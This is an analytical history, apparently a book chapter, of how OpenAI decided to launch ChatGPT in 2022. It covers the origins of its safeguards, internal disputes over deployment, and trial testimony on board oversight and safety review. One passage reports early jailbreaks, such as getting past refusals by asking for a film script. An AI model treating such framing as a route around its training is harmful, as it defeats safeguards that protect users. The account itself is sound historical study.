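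Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, traced it to a hackathon when he appeared on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in August 2025. Rachitsky describes him in *Inside ChatGPT* as part of the original hackathon team. Turley said OpenAI decided to make a consumer product around the time GPT-4 finished training. The API was a slow way to learn, because every change to a model broke customers' applications and users' complaints reached OpenAI only through developers. A group of volunteers built prototypes, including a meeting assistant and a coding tool, but testers kept wanting to use them for other things. After a couple of months the group chose an open-ended chatbot, because it would show what people wanted from the technology. OpenAI's reviewers had once treated open-endedness in customers' applications as a warning sign for much the same reason, since nobody could predict what people would do with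 them.

Staff disagreed about when to launch. Some wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was far stronger, or at least to polish the chatbot first. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model that had made up scientific research. Other staff reportedly feared that a competitor would launch before OpenAI did.

Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. With two weeks of November left, he chose the last day of the month, and Altman also favoured an early release. According to the New York Times report, Altman approved the launch about two weeks beforehand. Turley told Rachitsky that after so much prototyping he had announced, "In 10 days, we're going to ship this thing". All three accounts could be true, if Schulman won the argument, Altman approved the result and Turley set the pace. They credit the decision to people in research, management and product.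 None describes a safety team giving or withholding approval, or anyone consulting the nonprofit board, which according to later accounts did not know about the launch in advance.

On OpenAI's own podcast, Turley and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, recalled that whether to launch ChatGPT was still "a real decision" the night before (OpenAI, 2025). They said Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions that night and got acceptable answers to perhaps five. In their account, the concern was whether the public would find ChatGPT any good, not whether it might do harm.

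At about the same time, the team shortened the product's name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT because the original was hard to pronounce. Turley said they had used the longer name because they didn't expect the product to succeed. They also left out a history of past conversations so that they could get feedback sooner, although they expected users to want one.

### The safeguards and where they came from

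OpenAI wrote in its launch post that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had informed ChatGPT's safeguards. Most of those safeguards did come from earlier products, as the table shows. The table also lists two earlier restrictions that OpenAI did not apply to ChatGPT.

| Safeguard | Origin | Status in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing inappropriate requests | Human feedback training, from the alignment team | Method inherited; training to refuse was new |
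| Identifying itself as an AI | API rule against passing software off as human | Rule inherited; training the model to do it was new |
| Filter to warn about or block unsafe content | Moderation tool built for the API | Inherited |
| Red teaming by staff and outsiders | DALL·E 2 | Inherited |
| Early access for trusted users | DALL·E 2 | Inherited, with far fewer people |
| Safety comparison with earlier models | InstructGPT | Inherited |
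| Feedback form in the product, with a contest | Research on rewarding people who find harms | New |
| Waiting list | GPT-3 API and DALL·E 2 | Not used |
| Limits on topics and purposes | Production review for the API | Not used |

The refusals mattered most, because the InstructGPT researchers had named obedience to harmful instructions as perhaps their models' greatest limitation. Somebody evidently decided that ChatGPT should refuse, since Leike listed refusing among the things the chatbot was supposed to do, and OpenAI wrote that it had "made efforts" to bring it about. Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences, which makes it sound like a lucky by-product. Neither Agarwal nor Leike said who made the decision.

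Schulman confirmed to Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 that the method came from OpenAI's safety team. He had decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training. He was not on that team and had no need to share the credit, so his account is good support for Paul Christiano's version of the history.

OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and to flag some harmless content. The classifier behind it had no category for disinformation or medical spam, so OpenAI had to address those through ChatGPT's training.

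ChatGPT's makers give less detail about the red teaming. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model" and that outside groups did the same. Kim told The Verge that most of the system was ready two weeks before launch but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities, so the team cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red teaming. For DALL·E 2, by contrast, OpenAI had invited outside researchers about two months before the preview. "Everybody" must be an exaggeration, because an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023) reported that many employees who were not directly involved, some of them in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Some of them may have tested the model without knowing its release date, but they can't have had much say in it.

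Agarwal said the testing found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. OpenAI did not publish the results or issue a system card for ChatGPT, though it had issued one for DALL·E 2. It credited human feedback with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures. The InstructGPT experiments support this claim for made-up facts, but only weakly for toxic text.

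Schulman put the number of friends and relatives with early access at 30 or 40, while The Verge put it at about 50. Turley emailed each of them daily. This was a sensible way to find out whether people liked the chatbot, but not how strangers would abuse it. DALL·E 2's first users were no more representative, but there were many more of them.

Users could report harmful answers and filter mistakes through a form, and the best entries in a contest could win up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI was particularly interested in harm that might occur when nobody was trying to provoke it. In a footnote, it credited part of the inspiration to a proposal for "bug bounties" for algorithmic harms, modeled on the rewards companies pay for finding security flaws, and cited a 2020 report that Miles Brundage co-wrote. The contest is therefore a small sign that policy research influenced the launch, though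 it could only reveal problems after the public had encountered them.

OpenAI thanked 87 people at the end of the post, including Agarwal and Leike, Ryan Lowe and Long Ouyang, who had worked on InstructGPT. The list omits Brundage, Steven Adler and Tyna Eloundou, who had written *Lessons learned* with Leike and Agarwal earlier that year. This suggests that alignment researchers had a bigger part in ChatGPT than the staff who had spent two years studying misuse of the API, although a list of acknowledgements is not a record of who reviewed a product.

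### What staff expected and what happened

Almost nobody at OpenAI expected a large audience. The Verge reported that most employees guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users in an internal Slack poll, and that colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The Atlantic reported a betting pool on the first week in which the highest guess was 100,000, so the two stories disagree about whether anyone proposed a million. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* relayed Greg Brockman's admission to Fortune that he had been among those who didn't know "if this is going to work".

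ChatGPT passed a million users within five days of its launch. After two months it had more than 30 million, according to a New York Times report. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered that figure more reliable than the widely quoted 100 million. OpenAI had begun widening access to DALL·E 2 by adding 1,000 users a week, a rate at which ChatGPT would have taken 19 years to reach a million. ChatGPT had no waiting list, so server capacity was the main limit on its growth.

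Other evidence supports the claim by ChatGPT's makers that its success surprised them, though they had reason to exaggerate their surprise because it makes them look modest and excuses a light review. Users in Japan overloaded the site within hours, and OpenAI ran short of processors and database connections, which a company expecting millions of visitors would have prepared for. Schulman's explanation to Manke is plausible. He said staff had low expectations because they already had GPT-4 and found its weaker predecessor unexciting, and that testers liked the chatbot but "no one really raved about it". Fedus had told Heaven, more positively, that the private beta gave the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. Both descriptions could be fair, since Fedus later recalled that about a tenth of the test group used the chatbot every day.

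Turley's claim that OpenAI meant to wind ChatGPT down is less certain. He told Rachitsky that the team planned to collect data over the holidays and then shut it down, and on BG2Pod, another podcast, he said the plan was to run it for a month. But in the launch post OpenAI promised regular updates to the model and did not mention an end date. The team may have left the plan out of the announcement, but so far the evidence for it is Turley's memory.

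Users also found weaknesses in the first weeks. They got ChatGPT to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and code to steal credit card numbers. Some got around its refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its training. For example, it would refuse to explain how to take over the world but would write a film script in which a character explained it. An outside researcher quoted in *ChatGPT's most charming trick is also its biggest flaw* found it "pretty easy to get the guardrails to fall off". Many schools banned the chatbot because they feared cheating.

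Few of these failures surprised the makers. Leike and Agarwal said they had known jailbreaking was possible, and Schulman had worried most about factual errors before the launch. But he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and he thought better choices in collecting the training data could have reduced that problem. Agarwal said that after the launch, staff went through the worst examples, discussed how to fix each one, and added jailbreaks to the data for training and testing later models. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that on the fourth anniversary of the launch, Altman called the 2022 version a "bumbling preview".

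### Did a familiar model need a new review?

According to Heaven, the team prepared for this release much as they had for earlier ones, because they thought the standard they had set then was sufficient. Agarwal and Schulman defended this with an argument that can be put in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 was already in public use and had proved safe enough.
2. Testers found no kind of bad output from ChatGPT that GPT-3.5 did not also produce.
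3. In what Schulman called "limited evaluations", ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual and safer than earlier models.
4. Releasing it would therefore add little risk.

The second step has held up fairly well. A determined user could have got most of the first weeks' failures from earlier models, and LeCun, who had no reason to help OpenAI, agreed that the technology was not very new. The argument was also more reasonable for the audience that staff expected, because a flawed chatbot with 50,000 curious users would have been a modest addition to an API that tens of thousands of developers already used.

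The first step is weaker because much of GPT-3.5's safety record came from products that reviewers had checked and often restricted. Until late October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before offering a GPT-3.5 application to the public. OpenAI had only five weeks' experience without advance approval when it launched ChatGPT. It could not tell from the model's safety record what would happen when anyone with an account could ask the model almost anything.

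Schulman's explanation of ChatGPT's success also counts against the argument. He thought people liked it because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. OpenAI's 2019 review of GPT-2 had called an easy interface to a text generator a substantial threat. The makers compared the models and found little difference, but the risk also depended on who could use them and how easily.

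The third step compared the quality of answers, but the amount of harm also depends on how many answers people receive. If a new chatbot gives bad answers 10% less often than the old model but holds ten times as many conversations, it will give nine times as many bad answers in total. ChatGPT drew at least ten times as many users as most staff had predicted, so even if they had correctly estimated how often it would give bad answers, they would have badly underestimated the total.

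Agarwal came close to this point in March 2023, when she told Heaven that the context in which people use a model "really matters" and that a search engine needs to behave very differently from a playful chatbot. She was talking about Microsoft and Google, which had begun to add chatbots to search, but the same reasoning applies to moving GPT-3.5 from developers' products to a free website.

Schulman's test, that a new model should be better than those already available, is easy to apply and stops a company from releasing something worse. A further weakness is that the previous model's risks count as acceptable even if no one examined them closely, and each release that passes becomes part of the standard for the next.

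## Divisions over deployment in reporting and books

ChatGPT's makers say they argued mainly about when to launch it and whether people would like it. Journalists who interviewed a wider range of OpenAI's staff found older and angrier disagreements over whether the company should sell its models so quickly. Most of their reporting appeared after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, when almost everyone involved had taken a side.

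### Whom the journalists interviewed

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* in The Atlantic days after the dismissal, drawing on conversations with ten current and former employees. Hao was already writing a book about the company, and Willison noted that her research for it informed the article. The article and the book are therefore not independent sources where they agree.

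Hao interviewed about 260 people for *Empire of AI* (2025), about 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees. OpenAI and Altman did not cooperate. Hao argues that AI companies build their power by extracting labour and resources from people around the world, as empires did. She is therefore hard on OpenAI's executives, but nearly as hard on the safety researchers who opposed them.

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, who gave her interviews. In March 2026 she reported on Altman's feud with Dario Amodei in an article that To Vima republished. Her sources were current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the two leaders. The article has far more detail on who distrusted whom than on how OpenAI reviewed releases.

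Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke with Altman more than a dozen times for their New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). They conducted over 100 interviews, according to Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*. They also read memos that Ilya Sutskever sent to fellow directors in 2023. Sutskever and his colleagues had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for the memos. Tech Brew reports that Farrow and Marantz also had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI.

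Notes written at the time are usually more reliable than memories, but Sutskever assembled his material to persuade the board, and both men went on to found rival companies. Neither collection contains a single decisive document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Altman, wrote in *OpenAI #16* (2026) that the article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious.

### Research, safety and start-up

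Altman described OpenAI's staff as divided into rival groups, which Hao calls "clans". Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned web page about her book, lists them as Exploratory Research, Safety and Startup. Exploratory Research wanted to make models more capable, and Startup wanted to sell them as soon as possible. Safety wanted to prevent catastrophes, by which Hao mostly means those that much more advanced AI might cause, up to human extinction.

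Employees who dealt with spam or abuse on the API fit badly into this scheme. They cared about harm, but mainly present harm to people, and they worked mainly on the company's products. "Safety staff" in the broad sense therefore includes people outside Hao's Safety clan.

Hao connects the clan with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book, she explains that its followers multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. On this reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people counts as much as eight million certain deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks this way may worry less about the spam a product generates than about "acceleration risk", the danger that a release will set off a race and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI's rules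 for customers did not address this risk.

The movement also supplied OpenAI with staff. Hao reports that its donors gave more than $100 million to AI safety research in each of 2021 and 2022, more than double the earlier yearly average. Online forums encouraged people to take jobs at laboratories that seemed to need watching, including OpenAI. The Safety clan had lost many of its leading members to Anthropic, but it had new recruits by the time OpenAI released DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT.

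Outsiders later called the two extremes "Doomers" and "Boomers". The Boomers wanted to develop and spread AI as fast as possible, and their movement had started largely as a joke about effective altruism. These labels fit the disputes of 2023 better than those of 2020, when people on OpenAI's commercial side had non-ideological reasons to want a product.

Employees disagreed about where Altman stood because each side remembered times when he had seemed to support it. He told Farrow and Marantz that earlier in his career he had been "too much of a conflict avoider". A former director called this behavior lying. If either explanation is right, safety staff could leave a meeting with him wrongly believing they had won.

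### The quarrel over the GPT-3 API

Some members of the Safety clan say this happened with GPT-3. Hao's account begins with an agreement to build the model. One of Amodei's safety teams had been training simulated robots on human preferences, and he wanted to try the method on a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation about values. OpenAI's first GPT model was too weak, so he and his colleagues helped train larger ones. He came to think enlarging language models might be the fastest route to AGI.

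A larger model would also worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned of with GPT-2. According to Hao, Amodei argued that the company should build it as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He wanted to use all 10,000 processors that Microsoft was about to supply, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to enlarge the models more gradually. The other leaders backed Amodei for different reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet he could.

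None of those reasons required OpenAI to hold the model back once it was built, so the second half of Amodei's plan depended on people who saw little need for it. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained about Altman to individual directors. They said Altman had made the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 inevitable while letting opponents believe, until it was too late, that they had a real say.

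Shevlane's interviews did not establish whether anyone at OpenAI argued beforehand about the attention an API would bring. Hao's sources describe a dispute over the release itself, though they give only the losing side's account. Their account is consistent with Cameron's recollection that no safety employee proposed the API. If their account is right, even Amodei, who had led the team that built GPT-3, could not prevent its commercial release.

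The New Yorker describes a similar episode from 2019. In its account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal. The top item was the Charter's promise to help a rival project that came close to AGI first. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that it existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

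The API dispute's role in the founding of Anthropic is less certain. Hagey's report, republished by To Vima, describes years of quarrels over power and credit, including Amodei's refusal to let Brockman work on the language models. Hao thinks the founders wanted control as well as safety. Amodei did not object to selling AI as such. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he contrasted companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% market and 75% public good.

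### DALL·E 2 and pressure from researchers

The disagreement over DALL·E 2 in 2022 followed different lines. The most direct evidence is Miles Brundage's remark to Vox that some researchers were eager to release the model because others were catching up. In Hao's terms, part of the pressure came from the research clan. People who have spent a year or two on a model have their own reasons to want it released before a competitor's.

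The cautious side did well at first, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL·E 2 until late September. By then Stable Diffusion had been free to download for a month. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes article that cites excitement over such tools as one reason OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT. If so, the slow release of DALL·E 2 may have weakened the case for caution with ChatGPT, because staff who wanted to move faster could point to a rival that had won a huge following while OpenAI was still limiting access.

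### The rumour of an Anthropic chatbot

Hao and Warzel reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Reuters gave a fuller account in June 2026, which Inside Retail republished. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some employees had been building a "super-assistant" on OpenAI's most advanced models, while John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. At one point officials considered launching the chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

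In mid-November 2022, Altman heard the rumours about Anthropic and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the new plan as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

Anthropic did have a chatbot, the first version of Claude, which it had trained early in 2022. It later said that it had kept the model from the public to use it for safety research. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over hasty releases, yet the rumour of their unreleased chatbot hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT.

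The other accounts of the launch give different reasons.

| Account | Reason for the launch | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes (2023), quoted by Willison | More specialised tools had not caught on with staff, and Stable Diffusion had stirred up the field | An article that quotes Brockman |
| Hao and Warzel (2023) | The Anthropic rumour | Current and former employees |
| Nick Turley (2025) | An open-ended chatbot would show what people wanted from AI | His own recollection |
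| Reuters (2026), in Inside Retail | The Anthropic rumour | Four unnamed people |

These reasons can be reconciled because each explains a different decision. Turley explains why his team chose a general chatbot over a meeting assistant or a coding tool. Forbes explains why executives returned to the chatbot after shelving it that autumn. The rumour explains why it came out in November rather than the following March. The rumour is also consistent with the New York Times report that Altman approved the launch about two weeks beforehand, and with Turley's recollection of announcing that the team would ship in ten days.

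The rumour has fairly good support, but its sources can't be counted as six or seven separate witnesses, because Hao and Reuters both relied on unnamed people and some of them may be the same. Turley, who ran the project day to day, leaves Anthropic out of his account. He may not have known what prompted Altman, or he may prefer a story about users to one about a rival.

If OpenAI had kept to the planned March release, its safety staff would have had three and a half more months to prepare for a public chatbot. They might have spent that time on GPT-4 instead, and the public would have used a stronger model first. But OpenAI chose the November date because of competition, and nobody has suggested that the safety staff asked for it.

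### "Low-key research preview"

OpenAI's leaders presented ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and told employees not to call it a product launch, according to the Atlantic article cited in Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*. Hao and Warzel found that a few employees were uneasy about rushing out a chatbot when preparations for GPT-4 had already stretched the company. Others expected little trouble because OpenAI had already tested the underlying model, an argument Agarwal and Schulman later used to defend the release.

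Most of the people who might have objected had little chance to, because many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, missed the launch. After ChatGPT succeeded, staff made "low-key research preview" a running joke and put the phrase on laptop stickers, according to the passage Willison quotes.

The label was probably a sincere forecast. The highest guess in the staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, so employees had little reason to expect ChatGPT to be a major product, and OpenAI initially charged nothing for it. The label is less convincing as a description of the release's purpose, because researchers who only wanted to learn how people use a chatbot would not need to release it a few weeks before a competitor.

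OpenAI had also used the term more strictly in May 2022, when it applied it to DALL·E 2, which had a waiting list and a system card. ChatGPT had neither, though the term still suggested a limited trial.

### Strain after the launch

Intelligibberish says OpenAI's trust and safety team had barely a dozen people when ChatGPT became popular. The page is a weak source for the number, but Hao and Warzel also describe the team as small. If the figure is right, there were about 2.5 million users for each team member by the end of January 2023.

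Hao and Warzel report that managers then moved some of these employees from working on other kinds of abuse to fighting fraud, which was costing the company money. Some staff struggled with their mental health. Communication was so poor that people learned a colleague had been fired when the person's name disappeared from Slack.

Many members of the alignment team were uncomfortable with how quickly OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and built it into other products, because they thought their own safety work on it was insufficient. They wanted more time before the next product, while trust and safety employees needed more people and better tools for one already in use.

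Journalists have found clearer evidence of broken safety procedures for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee was supposed to review new models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book, reports that Altman told the board the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

The New Yorker adds that Microsoft released an early model in India without completing a required review, and that Altman did not mention this to the directors during many hours of briefing. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard of it when an employee took her aside after the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". The magazine calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, but Zvi Mowshowitz identifies it as GPT-4. If he is right, the incident shows how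 OpenAI and Microsoft treated the review process, but not whether ChatGPT itself went through it.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received 1% or 2%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, and she told him the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers on the team believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

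### Objections to the reporting

At least one Anthropic employee, who joined the company in 2021, has written that Hao is not a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee was replying to an online essay that quoted her book at length, and wrote that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong. They did not say which ones, citing a lack of time, but strongly disagreed with the essay and wrote that they would have quit and spoken out years ago if they had agreed with it.

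This objection deserves some weight on Anthropic's motives and later conduct, which an employee can judge better than an outsider, but it has less bearing on what happened at OpenAI in 2020. Hao's account of those events favours Anthropic's founders, presenting them as people Altman misled, and broadly agrees with Amodei's notes on the Microsoft deal.

Altman has answered many of the New Yorker's allegations, usually by saying that he does not recall a conversation or remembers it differently. The Amodeis say he accused them of plotting a coup, while he says he accused them only of "political behavior". Murati, who gave Sutskever material for his memos, told Farrow and Marantz that everything she had shared was accurate. In the memos, Sutskever accuses Altman of deceiving directors and executives about safety procedures, among other things, but the published extracts concern Altman's honesty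 far more than any one release, so they are poor evidence of who objected to DALL·E 2 or ChatGPT.

Hindsight is another difficulty, because people who lived through the fights of 2023 may remember the earlier years as more divided than they were. Fortune (2024) describes a clash between early employees, who came from research or safety, and hundreds who joined after ChatGPT, often from product, sales and marketing. The commercial side was much smaller before they arrived.

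### Safety researchers as builders

The "safety against product" framing also leaves out that products came from safety work. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao lists three safety projects that brought OpenAI commercial success: scaling laws, code generation and RLHF. This is best documented for RLHF, about which Christiano and Schulman independently say the same. Many of the Doomers felt that Altman had taken their work and twisted it towards something they opposed. They had reason to complain, but they had also built powerful models inside a company that needed money, and the API was a foreseeable result.

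People at OpenAI disagreed about both how fast to build models and how fast to release them. Amodei wanted to build quickly and release slowly, while Altman wanted to do both quickly. Some researchers disagreed with both men and favoured a more gradual approach to GPT-3, but they lost the argument before OpenAI had anything to sell. Their position was arguably the more cautious one for anyone who mainly feared a race towards AGI, yet Amodei argued for a huge model while heading several safety teams.

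People also did not stay in one camp. Sutskever tested ChatGPT the night before its launch and did not stop it, but a year later he tried to remove Altman. Murati ran research, product and safety together. In 2023 she told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to Hao's reporting as cited by Fortune (2025).

The safety researchers lacked control over a model once they had helped build it. Amodei seems to have recognized this by the end of 2020. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board. That would have freed him from the authority of Altman, who had pushed GPT-3 onto the market. Amodei left weeks later.

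## Sworn testimony on ChatGPT, the board and safety review

Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused the company, Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. In May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

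The verdict therefore did not decide any question about safety, or even which witnesses told the truth. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Musk's lawyers brought up release decisions mainly as examples of Altman keeping information from the people meant to supervise him.

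At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei wanted to report to the nonprofit board instead of to Altman. Two former directors testified that, two years later, the board knew little about ChatGPT.

### What the directors knew about ChatGPT

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert from Georgetown University, joined the board in 2021. In a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May, she said she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes the launch as one example in her account of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

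Toner had first made the claim publicly in May 2024, when she said on the podcast The TED AI Show, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Hetzner (2024) acknowledged in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that readers could attribute her criticisms to resentment, since she had helped to dismiss Altman and then lost her own board seat. But her account of the launch did not change between the podcast and the trial.

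Toner must have used "we" to mean only the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also sat on the board. OpenAI's structure relied on the outside directors to keep its executives in check.

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified in person on the same day. She said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. As Robertson and colleagues quote her, she objected to the lack of communication rather than to any danger in the chatbot. She also called the launch "that whole massive thing", a description that fits ChatGPT some weeks later but not on launch day, when almost nobody at OpenAI thought it was massive. The directors' concern may therefore have grown with the number of users.

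According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, a director from November 2018 to November 2023, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure had at first made her "cautiously optimistic" because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. The structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she came to doubt that they did. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Her reported testimony supports Toner's description of a pattern but adds nothing specific about ChatGPT.

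None of the three is reported as saying that the directors would have stopped the launch if they had known about it. The directors' ignorance still mattered to the safety staff because only the board could overrule Altman. Employees with doubts about ChatGPT could not count on the directors to ask about a product they had not heard of.

### Was ChatGPT too small to report?

Altman testified on 12 May, telling jurors "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, named four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or misleading people: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He described himself as an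 "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

These answers are about his honesty in general. In the reported testimony, he did not say that he had told the outside directors about ChatGPT, or explain why he hadn't. OpenAI's lawyers could search the company's messages, and an email telling the directors about ChatGPT in November 2022 would have disproved Toner's claim. The coverage of the trial mentions no such email, so her claim is very probably true.

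A better defence than the one Altman offered is that ChatGPT seemed too minor to report to the board. Part-time directors do not need to hear about every trial product. OpenAI presented this one as a low-key preview of a model already in use, and staff expected a small audience.

How convincing this is depends on what else the directors heard about. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in winter 2022 about three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Directors who heard about individual enhancements to an unreleased model could reasonably expect to hear about a new chatbot open to the public. The comparison is imperfect because that conversation may have taken place after ChatGPT's launch, when the directors had already complained.

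The defence justifies not asking the directors' permission better than it justifies not telling them. Altman reportedly approved the launch about two weeks beforehand, which left plenty of time to send them a short message. The board was responsible for OpenAI's mission, so it had concerns beyond the size of the audience. If a rumour about Anthropic set the launch date, as press accounts suggest, the directors had reason to care about that too, because OpenAI's Charter warned of a competitive race.

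Hardly anyone knew that the launch would be momentous, so Altman probably did not hide it from the board knowing this. It is more likely that he did not think he had to tell them.

### How the Deployment Safety Board was meant to work

OpenAI also had a second check on releases, the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft. Despite its name, this was a review committee and had nothing to do with the nonprofit's directors. Microsoft described the process in an account of its AI safety policies. The two companies set it up in 2021, before any law or public commitment required it, and it was supposed to work like this:

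1. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needed a review.
2. A model that reached a threshold had to go through review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", its use in further products.
3. Reviewers tried to find out what the model could do. They drew on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and on OpenAI's experience of releasing such systems.
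4. The committee decided what could go ahead. It could approve part of a proposal, as it did when it passed only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements.

Formally, this gave safety reviewers more power than production review had given them, because the committee could hold up OpenAI's own models and Microsoft's use of them. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

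Toner was less impressed. She testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She also testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, the reviews of 2021 and 2022 were fairly loose even when they took place.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India before the Deployment Safety Board had cleared it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker's investigation, says that Microsoft ran the test through its search engine, Bing, in 2022, without users' knowledge and against OpenAI's advice.

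Musk's lawyer and the account drawn from Keach Hagey's book both call the model GPT-4, so Zvi Mowshowitz is almost certainly right to correct the New Yorker about this. The month of the test is less clear. It came before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, possibly shortly before or shortly after ChatGPT's launch.

At the trial, Molo raised the matter with David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Business Insider reported that Molo listed earlier witnesses' accounts of Altman's actions, including complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the safety review. Schizer answered that if a chief executive withholds such information from the board, "it's a big problem".

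The complaint against Altman here is only that he didn't mention the test when he briefed the directors. Microsoft ran the test, and if OpenAI advised against it, somebody at OpenAI gave the right advice and Microsoft ignored it.

In 2020, OpenAI left it unclear whether its safety rules applied to Microsoft. By 2022, the two companies had a joint process that did apply to Microsoft, but Microsoft could evidently bypass it. Even if safety staff won an argument inside OpenAI, they could still lose control of the model once Microsoft had it.

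### Murati and the legal department

Mira Murati's recorded testimony, also played on 6 May, concerned a later model. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed this was true. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she then made sure the model went through the review anyway.

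The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which Molo named when he questioned Schizer. OpenAI announced it in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, so the episode cannot show how the company reviewed ChatGPT.

Molo's account also differed from Murati's. He put it to Schizer that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. But if Murati sent the model for review, the unreviewed release that Schizer condemned did not happen. Altman's statement to her would still have been false, but the safeguard would have worked because a senior executive checked what he said.

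Murati could testify to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not to what Altman believed. He may have lied or misunderstood his lawyers. She said her criticism of him was entirely about management, and she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She also said the directors who fired him "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Her "no" is more credible because someone trying to do him as much damage as possible would not have said these things.

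### Did ChatGPT go through the review?

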